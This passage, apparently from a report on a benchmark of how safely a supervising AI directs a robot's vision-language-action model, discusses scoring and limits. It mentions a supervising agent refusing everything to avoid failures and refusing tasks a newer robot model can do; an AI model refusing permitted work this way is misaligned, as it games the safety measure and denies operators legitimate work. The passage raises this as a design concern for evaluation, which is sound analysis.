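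- keeping the VLA from attempting tasks that are impossible or unlike its training, where confidence is low
- asking for human help with ambiguous instructions or uncertain scenes

The third is the closest to forecasting q, so the right answer depends on which VLA the agent supervises. The scoring would also have to penalise needless refusals, because an agent could otherwise prevent every VLA failure by refusing everything.

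Hansen and Xu describe the benchmark as a test of how safely a model directs a VLA, so the results measure the supervising model rather than the VLA's ability to assess itself. Google DeepMind has already changed the VLA, introducing Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026). A supervisor that had learned the earlier VLA's limits might refuse tasks that the new one can do.

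Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (2026) bars customers from using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. An operator in those fields would need some other safeguard, however well the model scores on the benchmark.
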